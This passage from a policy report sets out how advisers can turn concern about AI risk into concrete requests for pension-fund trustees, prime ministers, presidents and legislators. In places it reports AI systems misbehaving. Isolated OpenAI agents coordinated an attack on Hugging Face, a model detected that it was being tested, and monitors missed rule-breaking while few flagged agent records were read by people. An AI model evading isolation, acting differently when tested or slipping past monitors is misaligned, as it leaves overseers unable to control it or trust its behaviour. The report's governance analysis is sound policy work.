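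Some methods of persuasion deserve suspicion. Signé describes research on advocates who succeed by choosing who takes part, by keeping attention away from the controversial parts, and by moving in steps so small that decision-makers commit before they can see the whole plan. An adviser who wants to stop AI development but asks for annual safety reports without mentioning that aim is using the last method.

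One defence of such requests is that voters give elected officials powers to use, and can vote them out afterwards. AI companies also lobby the same officials much more often than campaigners do, at least in Britain. If the campaigners stopped, the companies would gain influence and the public would not. Campaigners also cannot count on public concern reaching politicians by itself. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media affected American policymakers' attention when people discussed the economy, but not when they discussed ethics.

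This defence works best for ministers and legislators who act openly. It is weaker for Mark Zuckerberg, whom voters can't remove, and for requests made in secret. It is also weaker when access depends on money, as it did in Kalla and Broockman's experiment, because campaigners who get meetings by donating can hardly claim to speak for everyone.

Advisers can answer much of the objection by publishing what they ask for, as ControlAI did with its letter to Burnham, and by preferring actions that a later parliament could reverse. Some details, such as how to defeat a security system, should stay private. But advisers have good reason not to make a request that would fail as soon as voters heard about it.

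### A test: ordering a halt to a training run

A government order to halt a training run is contested and might be decisive. It is also fairly reversible, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the last one. During a halt, however, expensive computers sit idle and rivals may catch up.

Under the November recommendations in California, officials could issue such an order if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي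 من الشركات* reports that the developer would have the first chance to contain the problem, and that its emergency plans would have to cover stopping training as well as restricting access to finished models. The recommendations are not binding, and the state does not currently have this power.

Someone who fears losing control of AI would welcome the power but doubt it is enough. A model that is learning to deceive its makers may give no compelling evidence until training is over. The Californian experts accept that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. Developers outside the state's reach could also continue despite the order, and some may be less careful than the company ordered to stop.

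Someone who fears concentrated state power would worry that an official could halt one company's work while sparing a favourite, or threaten a developer that refuses a military contract. Court review helps, but if an order takes effect before the hearing, a company could lose its lead even if the judge later overturns the order. The federal government gives this person more cause for worry. Conner reports that the Trump administration had not published its framework for AI models by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The unilateralist's curse also applies. If five states each gave one official the power to halt the same developers' work, the most alarmed official would decide for all five. Requiring several officials to agree would reduce that risk but slow down the order. This person also has reason to fear a company that nobody can stop, and so might accept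 a narrow power that expires unless the legislature renews it.

Someone who thinks the risk is small would expect the evidence never to appear, and an unused power does little harm. They would worry more about false alarms and about later officials lowering the standard of evidence. But they might still want developers to be able to stop their own systems, since even people who don't believe in superintelligence can want attacks by AI agents to end quickly. Such agents have already attacked governments and banks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

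| | Fears loss of control | Fears concentrated state power | Thinks the risk small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must show that they can stop a training run | Helps | Does little harm | Costs little |
| Officials may order a halt on strong evidence, with court review | Helps if the evidence comes in time | Acceptable with tight limits | Acceptable if rarely used |
| Officials halt the largest runs now, without specific evidence | Possibly decisive | Dangerous | A large cost for almost no benefit |

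Only the requirement that developers show they can stop a run is clearly robust. Californian legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and they could put this requirement in a separate bill so that it does not fail along with the more contested emergency power. The person who fears loss of control should support that bill, because no official can halt a run safely if the developer has never practised stopping one. They could reasonably object that the ability to stop a run is worthless if nobody ever uses it, so they should also ask the governor's lawyers to draft the wider order now.

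## How to search for actions

The Californian halt order is fairly easy to assess because the governor's experts have already written down who could issue it and when. Most influential people who want to reduce AI risk have no such proposal in front of them. An adviser can look for one in eight steps:

1. List the person's powers, including informal ones, such as who returns their calls.
2. List the decisions on which the risk depends.
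3. Find out who can make each decision and who can block it.
4. Match the two lists, marking every decision that the person could make, block or influence.
5. Draft the act so that it passes the five tests of a concrete action.
6. Estimate its leverage.
7. Show the draft to people who are likely to oppose it, then repair it or drop it.
8. Cut the list to between one and three requests.

Each action has to be drafted in specific terms before anyone estimates its chance of success, because a request like "more oversight" is too vague for a sensible guess. The list of requests has to be short because a busy person who receives ten will probably do the easiest one and feel finished.

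### Searching from both ends

In a forward search, we start from a person's powers and consider how they could use each one to reduce AI risk. In a backward search, we start from a way a catastrophe could happen, break it into stages, and identify whose decision could stop it at each stage. The Hugging Face incident was far from a catastrophe, but it illustrates how a backward search works.

| What went wrong | A decision that might have prevented it | Who could make it |
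|---|---|---|
| Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | Test the barriers between agents before the exercise | OpenAI's security staff |
| About 700 agents joined an attack on another company | Run hacking tests only on machines with no route to the internet | OpenAI's executives, or a regulator with power over internal tests |
| OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it to its own agents | Set a time limit for tracing an agent's actions, and practise meeting it | OpenAI's executives or board |

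A forward search on a senator's behalf tends to produce a speech, a hearing and a bill, whatever the problem. The senator can do these things, but some of them have little to do with the danger. The search also misses decisions made by other people whom the senator could influence.

A backward search finds decisions that matter, but often nobody the adviser knows can make them. It also depends on imagining the right accident. Hiring better engineers for a government testing agency might help a little in fifty scenarios without being decisive in any, so someone working backward from one scenario could easily miss it. The most promising actions are those that turn up in both searches.

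### Whom should the President call?

Thomas Kalil spent 16 years in the White House under Presidents Clinton and Obama, looking for ideas in science and technology that a president could act on. He described this work in *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House* (2017). By "policy entrepreneur", he means someone who gets a government to carry out an idea for better policy.

In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Becoming a policy entrepreneur (with Tom Kalil)* (2023), Kalil recalls that visitors often told him their subject was extremely important. When he asked what they wanted him to do about it, they said he should "make it a priority". When he asked what that would look like, many had no answer.

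In *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment*, Kalil describes how he started asking people to imagine 15 minutes in the Oval Office with the President, who tells them, "If you give me a good idea, I will call anyone on the planet." The call can include several people. They have to say whom the President should call and what he should ask each person to do.

The question forces people to say both who should act and what they should do, because the President needs someone to call and something to ask for. "The government should take AI seriously" fails because it doesn't name a person to call, and "Call Demis Hassabis" fails because it doesn't say what to ask him to do.

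Kalil's essay pairs the question with a magic laptop that makes any press release come true, as long as everyone named in it would plausibly be willing and able to do their part. That condition excludes a headline such as "All AI companies agree to stop tomorrow". The adviser can also use it to look for obstacles. If someone is willing but not able, Kalil asks whether somebody else could remove the obstacle.

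The question does not require a deadline, and it has visitors answer as if they had a president's powers. An adviser can fix the second problem by replacing the President in the question with the senator or the company owner and asking whom that person could call.

Finding the right person to call takes detailed knowledge of how institutions work. In *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Kalil compares two US funding agencies. The National Science Foundation keeps funding the same fields, so it usually needs extra money to start something new. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ends its projects after about four years, which frees roughly a quarter of its budget every year, and its programme managers arrive with their own ideas for spending it. Someone who wants DARPA to fund AI safety research should therefore look for a scientist who would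 work there, and spend less time trying to persuade the director.

Kalil also made his requests easy to grant. If he wanted his boss to win over a member of the Cabinet, he offered to draft the email. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship* turns this habit into the question of which documents somebody would have to write for the decision to happen. The first might be a draft rule for public comment for a new regulation, or a budget proposal for a research programme. The guide also recommends working backward from fixed dates, such as the annual defence bill or the President's State of the Union speech.

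His record probably makes this look easier than it would be for AI. His favourite success, a national programme for nanotechnology, had no opponents because almost nobody outside the science agencies knew what nanotechnology was. When he worked on the 1996 telecommunications law, a fight between parts of the industry left few options. AI regulation is much more like telecommunications, so an adviser should look especially hard for useful actions that nobody has organised to oppose.

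### Making an inventory of powers

*AI Policy Levers*, by Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021), is a good model for the first step. It reviews ten ways the US government could influence AI under laws that already existed, names the officials who decide whether to use each one, and estimates how likely they are to do so. For example, a committee chaired by the treasury secretary reviews foreign investments in American companies, and the president can block them. The ten range from research funding, which the government was already using, to a "born secret" rule like the one for nuclear weapons, which would classify AI research from the moment someone did it.

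The review treats these powers as tools of national security, for purposes such as strengthening American industry or keeping technology from rivals. An adviser worried about loss of control would have to reconsider what each power could do. Fischer and colleagues also left out informal influence. Kalil's list of presidential tools includes two informal ones: inviting people to the White House to make promises and recruiting talented people into government. An inventory for a minister or an executive should include equivalent informal tools.

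Several of the estimates have aged badly:

- The review found it hard to imagine why the government would apply the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 for mobilising industry, to AI. In October 2023 President Biden used it, in the order that Donald Trump later revoked, to make developers report on their largest training runs and share safety test results.
- It rated export controls as already in use and likely to expand. In October 2022 the government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its better chips there.
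- It thought voluntary government screening of research papers unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns. The review Trump set up in June 2026 is also voluntary, but covers new models rather than papers.
- It did not include buying shares. In August 2025 the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel.

Once officials were worried enough, they began using powers that had seemed far-fetched. An inventory should therefore keep powers that seem unlikely to be used and record what would have to change before anyone used them.

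### Existing lists

An adviser can look for possible decisions in published lists of safety measures and open problems. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorts safety measures into four categories and 23 subcategories, from board oversight to technical security. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also lists who should work on each problem. For example, it lists developers' safety and policy teams, outside evaluators and regulators for the problem of how to supervise a company's use of its own models before release. The adviser still has to find the individual within these groups.

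*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) classifies laws by the harm they address and by whom they regulate. It counts more than 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 passed. That rate, about one in eight, is a useful check on optimistic estimates of a bill's chances. Bills aimed at loss of control probably pass less often, since the total includes bills on popular subjects such as deepfakes.

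Most lists of actions are meant for a particular kind of reader. The steps that 80,000 Hours recommended in 2023 were mainly jobs and degrees, which are of little use to someone who already runs a bank. CSET's *The Policy Playbook* matches government powers to strategic goals. For people outside government, RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* describes what businesses and civil society can do under existing law, such as using markets to make safety more profitable.

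The list closest to this report's subject is *For Strategic Partners*, which the campaign group ControlAI wrote for influential people and organisations. The September 2025 version has five items. The table applies the five tests to them.

| Item | Who acts | What they do | By what power | By when | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the risk of extinction | Officials and authority figures | Make statements or add it to security assessments | Mostly their public position | No date | A published text |
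| Prepare for the risk | Governments | Adopt a doctrine, response plans and clear responsibilities | Not stated | No date | None given |
| Halt superintelligence | Legislatures or executives | Prohibit its development | A law or an executive decision | No start date | The prohibition |
| Require kill switches | Not stated | Require shutdown systems, with drills and government access | Not stated | No date | Drills, if anyone reports them |
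| Restrict precursors to superintelligence | Not stated | Restrict and monitor, for example, AIs that build other AIs | Not stated | No date | None given |

No item on the list names a person or a deadline, so none is a concrete action yet. This is partly because ControlAI wrote one page for everybody, and it invites influential readers to get in touch for individual advice. The list is still a useful starting point. Its most specific detail is the "fire drills" for shutting down an AI system. Someone inside or outside government could ask a particular company to hold one by a particular date.

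### What experts rank highest

Surveys of experts can help with the second step and with the estimates, though the early ones now have limited value. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 51 experts, out of 92 invited, on 50 things that leading AI companies might do. About 98 per cent agreed at least somewhat that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders audit models, restrict how people use them, and hire people to attack the models. This agreement helped to set a minimum standard, but it doesn't show which of the five an adviser should choose if they can make only one request.

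In October and November 2022, Räuker and Aird sent Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention, so even a goal that respondents clearly favored over the others would have needed further work before anyone could act on it. Rethink Priorities shares the results only on request.

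*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) has the best recent ranking of measures. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons, and answer again. Over three rounds, 24 American experts judged the desirability and feasibility of 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors came last. The experts also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

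The panel was small and answered in January and February 2025, before the cyberattacks of 2026, so its view of what is feasible may be out of date. Its ranking also combines d and s, which the leverage formula separates. Mandatory audits could reduce the risk more than voluntary standards (a higher d) and still rank below them if Congress is unlikely to require audits (a lower s). *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 93 per cent of respondents favoured mandatory rules on cybersecurity risks from AI. Both results can be right, because people often support laws that they don't expect to pass.

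*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much larger Delphi study, ranks risks using a late 2025 survey of 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, and competition between developers got the highest average severity ratings. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 16.6 per cent for competition.

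These probabilities are hard to take literally. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85 per cent. The risks overlap, which lowers that figure, and a loss of $100 billion is a much lower threshold than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The order of the risks is more useful than the percentages, and it suggests starting a backward search with dangerous capabilities and the race between companies.

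The experts held general-purpose AI developers and governments most responsible for addressing the risks. Most influential people belong to neither group, so their best action will often be to get a developer or a government to act.

### An example: the chair of a pension fund

Anna Keller is an invented person who chairs the trustees of an invented American pension fund for public employees. The fund has $300 billion, including $3 billion in shares of Alphabet, which owns Google and Google DeepMind. She has read about the Hugging Face incident and wants to know what she can do.

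She sets the agenda for the trustees' meetings and speaks for the fund in public, but she has only one vote among many. The trustees must also act in the financial interest of the fund's members, so she needs a financial reason for anything she proposes. She has a good one, because a fund invested across the whole economy cannot protect itself from a disaster that damages all of it.

The fund can vote at Alphabet's annual meeting, but even all the other shareholders combined cannot remove a director or pass a resolution if the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, vote together against it. Class A shares have one vote each, class B shares ten, and class C shares none. Page and Brin own most of the class B shares, which in 2025 gave them slightly more than half of all votes. If they have 52 per cent and oppose a proposal that wins 20 per cent, the proposal has won about 42 per cent of the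 votes they don't control. That may embarrass the board, but the board can ignore the result.

The fund can also propose resolutions. Under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules in 2025, anyone who had held $25,000 of voting shares for a year could put a proposal of up to 500 words on the ballot. Most proposals are only advisory, even if they win. Companies may leave out proposals about their ordinary business, and the SEC has become friendlier to companies that do. In November 2025 its staff stopped ruling on most disputes over omitted proposals for the coming season, and its chairman has questioned whether advisory proposals belong on the ballot at all. Keller's lawyers should check the current rules before filing.

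Shareholders have two other rights that don't depend on how many votes the founders have. Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law lets shareholders inspect board minutes and similar records if they have a proper purpose. If that purpose is to investigate wrongdoing, they need a credible basis for suspecting it. Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee serious risks.

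These rights have worked before. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015, a shareholder obtained the company's records and found no sign that the board regularly discussed food safety. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let his lawsuit go ahead. Two Michigan pension funds led a lawsuit over Alphabet's antitrust troubles, which the company settled in 2025 by agreeing to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. The founders' voting majority did not prevent the settlement, though the case took about four years.

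If we work backward from the incident, the last stage is the easiest for a shareholder to ask about. That stage is how long a developer takes to notice what its own agents have done. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that boards have poor means of finding out. It scored 12 AI companies on how they govern risk, and the median score was 20 per cent. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audits of AI risk, and eight scored zero for having an executive in charge of it. Alphabet's board could order an audit now, without a new law or its rivals' agreement.

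An adviser might then compare five requests, using the invented numbers below. The adviser initially sets h, the expected harm, to zero and measures c, the burden on Keller, in days of her time or an equivalent loss of goodwill. d, V and L are in chances per million.

| Request | p | s | d | V | c | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose that Alphabet audit how fast it detects rogue agents | 0.2 | 0.05 | 200 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
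| Adopt a rule for voting against directors of developers with no such audit | 0.15 | 0.02 | 500 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Propose equal votes for all Alphabet shares | 0.3 | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Sell the fund's Alphabet shares | 0.05 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.025 | 20 | 0.001 |
| Propose that Alphabet stop training larger models | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 |

Stopping training would reduce the risk most, but the founders would vote down a proposal to do so. The equal-votes proposal could pass only if the founders voted to give up their own control. Selling the shares would transfer them, probably at almost the same price, to another investor who might care less about safety.

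The audit proposal has a much better chance because it can succeed without winning the vote. Companies often accept part of a proposal in return for its withdrawal, and the 2025 rules required anyone filing a proposal to offer the company a meeting. The estimate of s depends on how willing Alphabet is to make such deals, so the adviser should use a spare day to ask funds that have filed proposals at Alphabet before.

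The voting rule would do little at Alphabet. But Keller's fund almost certainly also owns Microsoft and Amazon, where each share has one vote and no founder has a majority. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. An adviser who looked only at the company Keller asked about would have missed her best route to the developer whose agents caused the incident.

Both ideas have weaknesses, and the adviser should hear about them before Alphabet's lawyers do:

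- A company lawyer would call the details of security testing ordinary business and try to keep the proposal off the ballot. The draft should therefore ask for oversight by the board and leave the technical methods to the auditors.
- A security engineer would warn that a published audit could teach attackers where the gaps are. The company should publish how long detection took and whether that has improved, and keep the methods private.
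- A safety researcher would fear a box-ticking exercise that reassures everyone. If false reassurance did an expected harm of 2 in a million, it would cancel the proposal's whole value. An unannounced drill, borrowed from ControlAI's list, is harder to fake than a review of documents.
- A trustee might object that the fund is playing politics with other people's pensions. Keller can answer that an attack by its own agents could cost Alphabet a great deal in lawsuits and lost customers, and that an audit costs it very little.

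The last objection is the hardest to remove because some trustees will reject any request that mentions catastrophe. Keller can honestly make the financial case without mentioning catastrophe, as long as she doesn't hide that it is her main concern.

She should also have her lawyers draft a demand to inspect Alphabet's board records, but not send it yet. An attack by OpenAI's agents is a weak basis for suspecting Alphabet's directors of wrongdoing, but an incident at Google DeepMind might be a much stronger one, and she would then want to move quickly. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* reports that more than 70 per cent of the foreign policy experts surveyed in 2026 thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change in how the world governs AI.

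That leaves two requests to put to her now:

1. "By 18 December 2026, have the fund file a proposal for Alphabet's 2027 annual meeting. It should ask the board to commission an outside audit, including an unannounced drill, of how quickly Google DeepMind would detect and stop an attack by its own AI agents, and to publish the main results by the end of 2027. Offer to withdraw the proposal if the board agrees to this in writing, and publish the agreement."
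2. "By 31 March 2027, put a new voting rule to your trustees, and publish their decision. Under the rule, from 2028 the fund would vote against the director responsible for risk oversight at any AI developer it owns that has not commissioned an audit of this kind."

The first is urgent because Alphabet's deadline for proposals usually falls in late December, about five months before the meeting. If the trustees have to approve the filing, Keller will need to call a special meeting. An adviser who brings her the idea in January will have to wait a year to file, and should start with the voting rule instead.

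## What people in government can do

Anna Keller, the fictional pension fund chair, can only ask Alphabet to audit how quickly Google DeepMind would notice a rogue agent, while a legislature can require every developer to run such an audit. But no one person in a democracy holds all the power of the state, and advocates often ask a minister or senator for something that only a parliament or twenty other countries could deliver. Advocates can find a good request more easily if they first separate what the person can do alone from what needs other people's agreement.

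### What a prime minister can do alone

Heads of government can publish official advice, create committees, appoint ministers and call almost anyone. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, used these powers to found the AI Security Institute (originally called the AI Safety Institute) without needing a new law. He made a temporary taskforce permanent and gave it the job of testing AI models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

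Another government would probably have set up a testing body anyway, since the United States announced one the same week. But the Associated Press reports that the American body gets only about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Without Sunak, governments would probably have had much less expertise in testing AI by 2026, when another prime minister needed it.

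### Burnham's four steps

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham took or announced four steps on AI. He could finish only the first by himself.

| Step | What Burnham could do himself | What depends on others | What would show that it had worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the institute's letter to him | All of it | Whether anyone acts on the letter | A law, standard or company policy that responds to its findings |
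| Chair a Cabinet committee on AI | Create it and set its agenda | Departments' cooperation and any new laws | A published decision with a deadline |
| Seek a "Manchester Compact" | Put AI at the top of the G20 agenda | The agreement of other members | A text, by the end of the November 2027 summit, with duties that outsiders can check |
| Offer the institute's help to other states | Make the offer | States that accept and developers that give access | A joint test that changes a release or a rule |

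De Zoete and Burnikell, who direct the AI Security Institute, wrote the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary, each OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of AI agents' work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000.

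In the institute's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise this. When it monitored another model, it missed 19 per cent of known rule-breaking, and 51 per cent when it could also read that model's written reasoning.

The directors admit that they don't know when progress will speed up or by how much. According to a summary by the business site Inc. Russia, much of their evidence comes from the developers' own measurements, and shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress.

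Burnham gave up almost nothing by publishing the letter, and nobody could stop him. The letter gave legislators an official document to quote. It might do some harm if another government reads that AI could soon build its own successors and tries to build such AI first. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already published some of the most striking figures, so the letter probably gave rivals little new information.

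The committee has more power but has not yet used it, and 10 Downing Street announced no deadline or first decision for it. One obvious candidate is to keep Labour's 2024 manifesto promise of binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By December 2025 ministers had introduced no such bill, a delay criticised in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Burnham's November announcement includes a cyber security bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but no bill on frontier developers.

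The compact is the hardest of the four to achieve, because the G20 works by consensus and any member can block it. The United States is the most likely to do so, since President Trump rejects international control. The United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks at Sunak's summit in 2023, but two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

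Burnham could offer the compact to whichever countries are willing to join. Suppose a compact with American support has a 5 per cent chance of being agreed and one without it has a 50 per cent chance. The smaller compact is then the better aim if it would reduce the risk by more than a tenth as much as the larger one. It might not, because most frontier developers are American. It would reduce the risk more if its members also agreed to buy AI only from developers that accept outside testing.

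The timetable is also slow. The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, and The Straits Times reports that Burnham accepts the world cannot wait that long. The institute has promised draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026, which would be an earlier sign of progress. None of Burnham's four guardrails explicitly limits recursive self-improvement, although the Future of Life Institute's policy director had called for such limits in September (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*).

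Burnham's offer to other states builds on existing work. The AI Security Institute deepened its partnership with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and published a joint statement with Germany in June. But the institute can test unreleased models only because developers volunteer them, so Washington may be able to interrupt this service. In September newspapers reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

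Burnham has already promised these four steps, so an adviser should ask him for something new: "By 31 March 2027, publish a draft bill that makes testing by the AI Security Institute a condition of offering the most capable AI models in Britain." If he agreed, s would be high, because ministers control most of the Commons timetable and Labour won a large majority in 2024.

The bill might lead a developer to keep its best model out of Britain, or provoke the tariffs Trump has threatened against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. It also would not cover models that a developer uses only inside its American offices. But few companies would give up a market of Britain's size to avoid a few weeks of testing, and the institute would no longer depend on developers' goodwill to test models sold there.

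### Trump's two agreements

Unlike Burnham, Trump has authority over the country where most frontier developers work. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Four days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

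If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have mistaken an accident for an act of war. A direct line to Washington would have let American officials explain. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The channel with Beijing needed only two governments to agree, so it was much easier to get than a G20 compact.

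Trump argues against anything stricter partly by boasting. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that America has one. But his policy also comes from a worry, shared by many people in Washington, that rules for American companies would help China win. One could also argue that a president can react to a surprise faster than countries can revise a treaty.

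A president who relies on his own judgement still needs to know what is happening inside the companies, but the federal review of new models that Trump set up in June is voluntary. Trump's successor will also have to start again in January 2029, perhaps with worse judgement. Trump's own incident channel suggests that the rivalry with China doesn't rule out every agreement. Requiring developers to report accidents would hardly slow them down.

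The clearest result of the accord so far is that on 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). It is unclear whether any of the six companies has named an auditor under the accord, or whether American and Chinese officials held the exchange that was due by November. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic published new appeals for limits two months after signing, so they apparently did not think the accord was enough.

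Trump's informal power got quicker results, though for a different purpose. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during a scandal, and on 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, and by 23 November Huang had his job back, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia needs export licences from Trump's government, so Trump may have less influence over companies that don't. Even so, someone he listens to could ask him to call the six companies and get each to name its auditor by the end of January.

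### How Scott Wiener passed a law

A legislator can give a speech or introduce a bill almost alone, but changing the law takes a majority vote and usually the signature of a governor or president. Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, needed almost twenty months and two bills to do that.

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. He made concessions before the final votes, some at Anthropic's suggestion. He gave up a proposed state office for frontier models and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm had happened. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone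 used them in risky settings.

Newsom also asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise him. In January 2025 Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, which at first did little more than protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In June the governor's experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended more openness from developers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener added versions of both to SB 53 the next month. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

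Wiener's second attempt went better partly because he built it around advice that Newsom, who held the veto, had asked for. Newsom would have found it hard to dismiss his own experts as alarmists. An adviser to any legislator can copy this by finding out what advice the governor or minister has already commissioned and when it will be published.

The trade-off was a weaker law, without SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and one such penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Losing control of a model is reportable only if someone dies or is injured, or if the case fits another narrow category, so the Hugging Face attack might not have been a reportable incident.

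But SB 53 does cover developers' internal use of their models, which most rules miss. According to ai-monitor, the institute warns in its letter that developers use their best models internally for months before release, and ai-monitor concludes that regulation aimed at products comes too late. Under SB 53, large developers must give the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A legislator elsewhere could start from that clause and add a larger fine. New York has already passed a law that borrows heavily from California's.

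### Attaching chip controls to the defence bill

Members of Congress who want to pass a contested measure often try to add it to the annual defence bill. Each chamber passes its own version, negotiators merge the two, and both chambers vote on the result. By then, anyone who wants to defeat one clause has to vote against the whole package, including a pay rise for soldiers.

Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill improves its chances, but it still has to survive negotiations, which is the hard part. In 2025 the Senate's version of the NDAA included the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them, but the House version did not, according to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the act with White House support, and the final law left it out. The law did add new limits on American investment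 in sensitive foreign technology, including AI, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026).

In 2026 supporters of chip controls tried again with three measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor stocks of them.
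- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including sales by companies in allied countries.

The sponsors had done much of the work before the autumn. In January, a House committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2, over the objections of Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The Nvidia scandal began later, with reports that American intelligence officials suspected a woman close to Huang of working for China, allegations that Beijing has called unfounded. Within days of Huang acknowledging the affair, sponsors from both parties cited the scandal as a reason to put their bills in the defence package, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

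Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person who could have kept the three measures out of the package. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports, citing unnamed sources, that he agreed to them on 3 December, after House and Senate leaders had done so. The measures were then likely to become law, but Congress had not yet voted on the final package. An hour with Scott's staff before he agreed might have mattered a great deal, whereas an adviser who spent November trying to persuade Elizabeth Warren would have had almost no effect, because she already backed all three.

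It is harder to say whether the measures reduce the risk from AI. Keeping the best chips from China could give American developers a larger lead, but that would help only if they used it to be more careful. It could also make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate on safety. The Chip Security Act is the most robust of the three, because any future agreement to limit large training runs would require a way to locate the chips. Nvidia and other chip companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia has since announced that some of its foreign customers must use software that can track chips.

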